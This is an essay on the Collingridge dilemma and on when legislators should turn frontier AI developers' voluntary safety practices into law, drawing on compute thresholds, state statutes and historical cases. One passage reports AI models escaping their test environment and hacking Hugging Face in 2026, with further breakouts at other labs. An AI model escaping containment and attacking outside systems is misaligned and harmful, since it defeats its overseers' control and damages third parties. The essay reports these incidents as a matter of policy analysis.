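# The Collingridge dilemma and when to turn voluntary AI safety practice into law

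## What the Collingridge dilemma says and how it applies to AI safety law

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that a new technology is easy to change only while people know too little about its effects, and that by the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, called it the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now a standard reference in technology policy, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite it much more often than they engage with the argument behind it.

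Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted safety measures that no law required. The dilemma bears on AI law because legislators now have to decide which of those measures to make compulsory, and when.

### The information problem and the power problem

Collingridge started from two conditions, quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. The two conditions seldom hold together. In a technology's early years, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control (the information problem). Later the harm is plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (the power problem).

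Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the scale of the air pollution that followed or the problems with lead in petrol. Today anyone can measure those effects, but changing the car means changing much else. Collingridge calls this entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe it as dependencies among technologies that keep each of them on its existing path. Firms, users and institutions also adjust to the technology, and some of them gain an interest in keeping it as it is.

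The dilemma is too strong if taken literally, because it would make control hopeless. Croy rewrote it as a formal argument and rejected the premise that a technology is either too young to understand or too old to change. He argued that most technologies lie somewhere in between and that prediction improves by degrees. For example, the electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which is a serious gap for a legislator deciding when to act.

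The historical record also counts against the extreme version. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments managed many risks well. Some of these risks came from new machines but caused harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants. Others, as in nuclear power and civil aviation, arose in complicated systems that few people could fully analyse. But competent organisations ran those systems, often at a few sites, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The article's harder cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

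General-purpose AI fits that last description fairly well, so the good record on pollution and aircraft only partly carries over. But as with nuclear power, only a handful of companies can afford to work at the frontier, so a regulator has few organisations to watch as long as that remains true.

The dilemma is easy to confuse with two related ideas. One is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The other is Collingridge's own remedy, which is to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo easily. One can accept his diagnosis without accepting this remedy, and vice versa.

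### What frontier developers do voluntarily

The central practice is the voluntary safety framework, a document in which a frontier developer says how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. A typical framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will add if a model comes close to having them. Developers also test whether their models have these capabilities, report incidents, and let outsiders test the models, sometimes before release. In the United States, much of that outside testing runs through a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules.

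These practices took shape quickly. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would put new systems through security testing before release, with some of the testing done by independent experts. Two months later, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which now have 20 signatories, and promised to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025), written at the Paris summit, discusses new or updated documents from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates.

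Publishing a safety framework does not guarantee that a company does the work it describes. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both assessments come from organisations that want stricter practice, and the index is more than a year old, but the differences they found between companies are large.

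Voluntary practice also does not quite fit the dilemma as Collingridge described it. Liebert and Schmidt point out that he pictured control as something that actors outside the research process, such as politicians, impose on a technology. Under a voluntary safety framework, control comes from inside, from the people who first learn what a model can do. This eases the information problem, but a company can still drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the commitment in 2025.

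### Hardening and its degrees

Hardening means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty that a government can enforce. Wildeford regards this as the ordinary route for safety rules. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations, and federal regulation later built on them. A practice can harden to different degrees, which matters for deciding when to harden it.

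The mildest form requires companies to publish a framework. Each company still decides what goes into its framework, but the public and the government can see it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Several state legislatures then shifted their emphasis from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

A duty to follow the framework goes further, because it makes the company's own commitments enforceable. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. The developer may still rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. Because the Act doesn't fix how much a developer must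 promise, one that promises more takes on more legal risk.

A duty to meet a government standard closes that gap. A legislature or agency must then define what counts as an adequate test or a sufficient safeguard. Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, which requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. The law sets a procedure but not the level of safety a model must reach.

The most restrictive option is to give officials the power to stop a model's release or take it off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators were negotiating a draft bill in September 2026 that would give federal officials this power.

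The information problem is worse for some of these measures than for others. A legislature can require publication while knowing very little about safe practice, and it will learn something from the published documents. To set a standard, it needs to know which tests work. Officials can block a model sensibly only if they can judge that particular system, probably in a hurry.

### The law in December 2026

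The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. These duties apply to models above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations used in training, and to smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

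California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework and comply with it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury.

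Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act uses the same size limits as California's law but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

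The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block the launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the order's testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government can still restrict access to models by other means. CSIS describes an export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that barred people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

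| 5 December 2026 | Duty to publish a framework | Duty to follow it | Government standard | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Through the Code of Practice, for signatories | Through the Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, in broad terms | Yes |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | No | No |
| US federal | No | No | No | No general power; export controls only |

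American legislatures have tended to write into law what the companies were already doing. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In the RAISE Act's findings, New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had made published frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them gave the public enough consistent information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

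This record may show that companies tried things out and lawmakers sensibly copied what worked. It may instead show that the industry already has enough influence to decide how far the law can go, which would mean that the power problem has arrived. The history of outside testing gives some support to the second reading. An early version of the RAISE Act required such testing, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. A July 2025 amendment added a similar duty to SB 53, but a later one removed it. Yet Illinois kept its version. A shortage of qualified evaluators, rather than industry influence, may also explain some of the caution, and the EU's code excuses a company that cannot find any. The evidence so far does not settle which reading is right.

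### Too early or too late

A legislature that acts too early may regulate the wrong thing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that many people associated with distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A version of the RAISE Act then included a special category for distilled models. As CSIS points out, other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which the rule would not have covered. New York's legislators dropped the category before the Act was final, so the mistake did almost no harm, but it would have been harder to fix in a statute already in force.

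Early law can also do more harm than good. Critics such as the R Street Institute, in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, argue that even SB 53's disclosure duties could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and burden firms with paperwork. Wildeford cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act, an American statute whose reviews can take four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. That law did not regulate a young technology, so it offers little evidence about the information problem, but it does illustrate how long a badly fitting duty can last.

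Waiting too long also carries risks. While safety practice stays voluntary, a developer that spends time and money on it may fall behind one that does not, so each has a reason to skimp on safety even if all would prefer that nobody did. Many safety laws have followed a disaster. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford objects to relying on disasters to prompt AI safety laws because the first one might be too large to learn from. Even without a disaster, a government that waits may find that customers, investors and other industries depend so heavily on current practice that changing it would be too disruptive.

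How bad each error would be depends on the practice and on how strict the law is. A premature duty to publish wastes some staff time and might leak a secret. A premature power to block models, based on tests that do not work, could keep a useful model from millions of people or allow the release of a dangerous one. Legislators therefore have to decide the timing for each voluntary practice separately, judging whether they know enough to make it law, how strict the law should be, and how much harder it will be to legislate if they wait.

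## Collingridge's own remedy: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge thought forecasts about a young technology were worth very little. Early control would have to rest on such forecasts, so he did not recommend that governments regulate every technology as early as they can. But he did not think control was hopeless either. He focused instead on the late side of the dilemma and asked why mature technologies are so hard to change. Part of his answer was that people commit themselves at the start to technologies and plans that are hard to change later. If they chose ones that were easier to change, they could wait for harm to appear and still deal with it.

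Collingridge called such a decision "corrigible". "Correctable" is less ambiguous here, because AI researchers call a system corrigible when it lets people correct it or switch it off.

### Deciding under ignorance

The remedy follows from a view about what decision-makers can know. In standard decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the best average result. If a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and a failure would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £1 million, so a repair that removes the danger is worth up to that amount. Theorists call this a decision under risk. Under ignorance, the planner cannot list all the outcomes, and so cannot assign probabilities to the missing ones. For example, a government assessing the car in 1908 would not have known to list lead pollution.

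Collingridge thought that most important decisions about new technology are of this second sort. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that people can never prove their beliefs right and can only discover that some are wrong. As Genus and Stirling explain, he therefore rejected what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it beforehand. Horner, who applied the argument to computer ethics, doubts that model because decisions concern the future and full information exists only about the past. Collingridge thought a sensible decision-maker expects to be wrong and arranges to find out without great loss. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* places him in a tradition that began with the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that governments usually do best by taking small steps and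 learning from trial and error.

### The criteria

The main criterion is ease of correction. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake does little damage before people discover it, and if they can discover it and repair the damage quickly and cheaply.

Ease of control applies the same idea to a system that someone has to monitor and adjust. Such a system is easy to control if it responds quickly to a correction and loses little performance while it is off course. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less money.

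Flexibility means keeping options open. An electricity system of many small generators leaves more choices than one that depends on a few very large stations, although it gives up some economies of scale. Collingridge also warned that options close as time passes, so doing nothing is not always the flexible choice.

Collingridge also looked for options that were, in his term, insensitive to error. People who choose such an option wrongly end up nearly as well off as they would have been with the right choice.

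Collingridge regarded ease of correction, ease of control and flexibility as equivalent, and he accepted that getting them usually means giving something up. He wrote mainly about machines and large projects, but a statute is also a decision that may turn out to be wrong, so a legislature can judge a proposed law by the same criteria. These criteria do not favour early or late law in general. An early statute that legislators can easily correct may be better than waiting, while one that commits an industry to a particular test for decades may be worse.

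### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop the engine of its new Cadillac from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how little scrutiny that choice received. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, but admitted he had no experimental data. The company then paid a government bureau to test the compound on animals, on terms that let the manufacturer comment on and approve the drafts.

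At a one-day hearing in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. For several decades, almost all the research came from the industry and scientists it sponsored. Independent researchers did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that the lead in people's bodies was hundreds of times above pre-industrial levels. Collingridge's work on expertise covers this failure. Genus and Stirling describe his "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and other people have little chance of catching their errors. It is named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

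Meanwhile, engines and fuel had developed together. The US Department of Energy shows that compression ratios, a measure of how tightly an engine squeezes its fuel, rose alongside octane ratings from the 1920s to the 1970s. A transport minister explains in Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, that high-compression engines need high-octane fuel, which becomes steadily harder and more expensive to make as refiners take the lead out. Below a certain level of lead, it made sense to change the engines as well.

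The phase-outs in America and Europe came 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning. Lead levels in children's blood then fell quickly, so the correction worked once governments made it. But most of the harm to children who had already absorbed lead was permanent, and the lead is still in the soil.

By Collingridge's criteria this was a terrible decision, because people were slow to discover the mistake and could repair only part of the great damage it did. It is a weaker example of the dilemma itself. Nobody could have foreseen the problem in 1908, but by 1925 several experts had described it, and Needleman and Gee report that an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Money explains the choice better than ignorance does, since the alternatives were likely to be much less profitable.

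### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was hard to reverse mainly because of its scale. A station takes years to plan and build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital, and depends on specialised infrastructure such as uranium enrichment. A country that builds stations for demand that never arrives finds out after it has spent the money. Collingridge treated these four features as warning signs that a technology would be hard to reverse, and Genus and Stirling note that he also looked for them in high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

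He also described a "hedging circle" that hid the mistake. Planners overestimated energy demand to be safe and built enough large power stations to meet their forecasts. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. Because planners saw error as failing to meet forecast demand, building another large station always looked cautious, while smaller stations or energy efficiency looked risky.

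In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, law professor Edward Parson counts civilian nuclear power as a success. He reports no projected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident and almost none among the public from Fukushima, where the evacuation killed roughly fifty people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he uses an estimate of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

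This contradicts Collingridge less than it appears to. Parson counts deaths, while the hedging circle is about building the wrong power stations and being unable to change course, which can be a very expensive mistake even if the stations are safe. The safety record does show that an inflexible technology need not be dangerous. Operators made up for poor reversibility with prevention. Prevention matters for AI too, because some failures might be impossible to correct however flexible the law is. But it has limits, since Parson lists the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as unresolved risks.

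### Can correctability guide a choice?

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice fails when people most need it. Correctability costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on the cost of monitoring and the damage an error would do. Nobody can measure either in a technology's early days. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks that "keep your options open" gives no guidance as it stands. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so what matters is how many good ones remain, and identifying those requires some ability to predict. Finally, Croy notes that mistakes may be rare or trivial, and that an urgent goal, such as finding a cure for AIDS, may justify a less flexible approach.

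Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replies that flexibility is not the purpose of a technology, and that people can judge whether flexibility is worth what they give up for it only by considering its likely results.

Each of them is right about part of the problem. Planners can tell a reactor that takes ten years to build will be slow to change, even if they have no idea why they might want to change it. So they can rank options by correctability while knowing very little. But to decide how much to give up for a more correctable option, they need at least a rough idea of how bad the errors could be. Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. When people know little, they should pursue varied options, including some that are correctable, then narrow the set as their predictions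 improve. American states are doing something like this with AI law, though probably by accident.

Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma. They think it assumes that innovation moves in a line from science to technology to the market, and that useful knowledge means predictions about the end of that process. They argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can examine its aims and potential while researchers are still setting the agenda, without predicting its final effects. They add that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and questioned this narrow view of knowledge.

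This correction is useful but limited. General Motors' aim of stopping engine knock gave no sign that children would be poisoned, though the known properties of lead did. Officials may learn from an AI developer's plans which abilities it is trying to build, but not which others will appear along the way. Liebert and Schmidt also worry that people who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. That would follow if the criteria were a minimum standard that every technology had to meet, but not if people use them to compare options, as Croy suggests.

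### Who does the correcting?

Genus and Stirling mainly complain that Collingridge says too little about power. He wanted affected people to take part in decisions, and wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could be heard over stronger ones. When an earlier critic accused him of separating technology from society, he replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. That answers the critic, but it does not explain how to choose the participants or ensure that weaker groups are heard. The veto might even make matters worse, because any group that gained from a bad rule could block its correction.

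Genus and Stirling also see a tension between taking small steps and solving problems that require fast, large-scale change, such as climate change. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a large one, but concede that the tension remains. Anyone who expects AI to advance very quickly has the same reason to doubt that small legal steps will be enough.

Parson's response to the dilemma gives more weight to speed and expertise. When waiting for better knowledge could allow serious harm, he wants governments to take seriously risks that are more speculative, and to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need. Because some of those controls will be wrong, officials must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He would therefore give technically competent bodies more authority, including some power to define which technologies and uses a rule covers.

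That would make rules quicker to correct, but Parson acknowledges that it would also move power away from elected bodies and raise questions about accountability. Genus and Stirling would instead move power towards citizens and groups that governments usually leave out. An expert agency can revise a technical rule faster than a legislature can, but the history of lead suggests a serious danger that an agency that depends on the industry for its information will be slow to see that the rule needs revising.

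### Applying the criteria to a duty to publish

A duty to publish a safety framework, like California's, could be a mistake in several ways, some of which would show much sooner than others. If the paperwork costs more than it is worth, developers will notice within the first year or so and have good reason to complain. If they fill their frameworks with vague promises, anyone can see this by comparing a few. It is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Incident reports and outside testing would help. Without them, an accident might be the first clear sign that a framework was not working.

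Most of these mistakes would do little harm. California's main duties apply only to very large developers, for whom writing and updating a document is a small expense. A leaked security weakness could do more harm, and repealing the law would not make it secret again, so legislators have good reason to let companies withhold such details. False reassurance could do the most harm, if officials put off stronger measures because the published frameworks look sound.

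Despite these drawbacks, publication makes other mistakes easier to find. Outsiders can compare companies' promises and notice when a company weakens its own. Waiting to legislate keeps the choice of law open, a benefit economists call option value, but it also leaves companies free to stop publishing.

*Reversible Experiments*, a paper on burying nuclear waste, tests reversibility by whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to an alternative and whether people can undo the consequences. A publication duty does fairly well on both tests, except where secrets leak. For example, New York's law lets a developer fix a bad framework itself. Changing the duty takes a new statute, which is slower, although a sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider the duty on a fixed date.

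Correcting a law takes both the formal power to change it and somebody who wants the change and has enough influence to get it. Developers know when a rule hurts them and can afford to lobby against it, but members of the public who would benefit from a stricter rule may not know that anything is wrong. Legislators will therefore probably be quicker to correct a publication duty that requires too much than one that requires too little.

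## How early rules miss their target or go out of date

An AI safety law has to define which models it covers, which dangers count and what developers must do about them. Legislators base those definitions on what they know at the time, so a definition that fitted well in 2023 may fit badly by 2026.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars usually discuss this as part of the pacing problem, the difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four problems. A new technology may need its own law because no existing rule deals with it. It may be unclear whether an existing rule applies. A rule may clearly apply but cover too much or too little, or it may lose its purpose because the practice it governed has died out. Only a missing rule is a reason to legislate early. Poor fit and loss of purpose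 affect laws already in force, so an early AI statute could suffer from both.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection edited by Gary Marchant and two colleagues, puts more weight on speed. Marchant argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. His remedies included laws that expire and "soft law", such as standards, guidance and codes that nobody can enforce in court. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy writer, went further in 2018. He thought the gap was already pushing governments from traditional regulation of new technology towards soft law, and he saw little reason to resist that shift.

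Other writers see the same gap but want law sooner. The law professor Nathan Cortez argued in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that agencies often do better with decisive, well-timed rules than with years of tentative guidance. In one of his examples, the US Food and Drug Administration drafted a policy on medical software in the late 1980s, never finished it, and withdrew it in 2005, long after hospitals had come to depend on such software.

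A legislature that needs three years to pass a law should start early when it can roughly foresee the danger and leave the job to a faster body when it cannot, so slowness alone does not settle this disagreement. Soft law can also go out of date, as the medical software policy did, but an outdated statute is usually harder to remove. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and they recommend that governments build expertise before committing to detailed rules.

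### Wrong dangers, weak controls and harmless firms

About seven months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI models caused an incident that its drafters had not provided for. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The drafters had considered loss of control, but they made it reportable mainly when it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

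The public learned of the hack anyway, because OpenAI disclosed it. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely matches the Hugging Face hack, but a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data would apparently fall outside the new duty. A legislature that copied the proposal might therefore target the wrong danger again.

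Early rules can also turn a weak safeguard into the standard. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance that encouraged complicated passwords and regular changes. Employers and auditors copied it for years. People made small, predictable changes, such as adding 1 to the number at the end, and in 2017 the institute told organisations to stop requiring routine changes. The institute could rewrite its own guidance, but a legislature that had put the same advice into a statute would have needed a new statute to remove it.

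An AI law would make the equivalent mistake if it required a particular test. Most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models, saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Once every leading model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Developers might still have to run it, and a regulator might still treat the result as evidence of care. New York and California have avoided this so far by letting developers choose the tests, though this also lets them choose easy ones.

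Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is a classic case of a rule that burdened people who posed little risk. Parliament was worried about heavy steam engines on public roads, so it limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. When light motor cars arrived, the law treated them as locomotives too. Parliament had dropped the flag requirement in 1878 but did not exempt light vehicles from the remaining rules until 1896. Britain had very few cars before the mid-1890s, so the direct harm was probably modest, although the law may have discouraged people from building them.

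Legislators writing AI law have tried to avoid the same mistake by using size thresholds, which exempt small companies and save officials from judging the danger of every model. But how well these thresholds work depends on how closely size tracks danger.

### Thresholds in operations and dollars

Training compute was a good measure when legislators adopted it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a very large training run takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can see who is attempting one. For several years, larger runs also produced more capable models fairly predictably. The American figure of 10^26 operations appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose drafters meant the Commerce Department to replace it with something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the number had spread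 to state bills, and it is now in California's and New York's statutes.

A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford a run of that size, and the rule starts to cover small companies. SB 1047's drafters guarded against this by covering only models whose training also cost more than $100 million. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and the rule starts to miss models it was meant to cover. A cost minimum makes this second problem worse because it also exempts models that become cheaper to train.

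The second problem showed up almost at once. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and three months later DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. The final training run had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. The report also allows a rough estimate of the number of operations. The usual method multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active at one time and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data:

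6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3 therefore used about 3% of the operations and 6% of the money that would have brought it under SB 1047. It also used fewer operations than the EU's threshold of 10^25. R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors in January 2025, was built on V3, and DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000.

The $6 million figure was the price of one successful training run, but many people took it to be the whole cost of catching up with the leading American companies. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which the company owned but priced as if it had rented them. A newcomer would therefore have needed more than $6 million to build V3.

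For SB 1047, however, these omissions make no difference. The bill measured cost by the market price of the computing used in training, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. Even if the company had spent a billion dollars on research and equipment, its model would have stayed far below the line. (California might have struggled to enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou in any case.)

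Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that DeepSeek was following others, since OpenAI had already shown a comparable reasoning model. If the leading developers always reach a dangerous ability first, and need the largest training runs to do so, a high threshold still covers the models that matter most. Test results from those models would give some warning about the cheaper models that come later.

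This answer works only while the leading developers' models stay above the threshold, and by 2026 some did not. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and so has access to the records. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that many models used "considerably less" and cites a clarification that the total includes post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. The clarification matters legally because SB 53 also counts post-training.

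A 10^26 threshold would have missed most of those models but probably still covered Anthropic. SB 53 covers a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" implies that Anthropic trained some. One commenter in the same thread guesses that these include its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. As a covered developer, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework. But it would have to publish new-model reports and report critical incidents only for models above 10^26, so it could lawfully have released most of its 2026 models without doing either. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the statute, however capable those models were.

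The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner such a line goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/6^t operations in t years. The requirement falls tenfold, which is the gap between the American and European lines, in about 15 months, and by a factor of 216 in three years. These figures are averages across many abilities, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous one may fall faster or more slowly.

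Some estimates of the rate are much higher. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the tenfold fall would take less than seven months. A commenter objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look extraordinarily efficient by comparison. The objection to the number seems right, but a legislator might still care about the higher rate, since it describes how much less computing a follower needs to match a leader that used it inefficiently.

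In early 2025, Caputo expected thresholds to fail partly for another reason. He cited reports that scaling up pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training, was bringing smaller gains, and that companies were turning to models that use more computing on each answer. But in Kaplan's charts, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that pretraining did not stall. The thresholds still went out of date, because developers learned to get more from each computing operation.

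The state laws measure the computing used to train a single model, which turned out to be a small part of what a leading developer does with its chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the price DeepSeek reported, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. A rule based on a company's total use of computing would easily have covered Anthropic.

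### The Audio Home Recording Act

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of failed anticipation. They say the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Record companies had feared that digital tape recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that allowed copies of an original recording but blocked copies of those copies. It also made manufacturers and importers pay a royalty on digital recorders and blank media.

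Digital tape never became popular with consumers. By the late 1990s they were copying compact discs onto computers and compressing the songs into MP3 files. In 1998 the record industry's trade association sued Diamond Multimedia, which made a portable MP3 player called the Rio. A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in 1999. It held that a computer was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, because its main purpose was not recording music, and that the Rio was not one either, because it copied its songs from a computer. The Act therefore did not cover the machines that people were using for the copying Congress had worried about.

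Computers were already well known in 1992. The court found that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately, and that the computer industry would have fought the bill without it. So the Act failed partly because a powerful industry had negotiated an exemption from the start, and better forecasting would not necessarily have changed that. The Act still did some lasting good by protecting consumers from infringement suits over private, noncommercial copying with the devices and media it covered.

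### The nuclear power argument

People who oppose early AI law often point to nuclear power. In Winter and Bullock's sympathetic account of the argument, heavy regulation arguably made reactors too expensive to build, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear electricity would have prevented. Parson's estimate of deaths from American coal power in 2010 is a reason to take the claim seriously.

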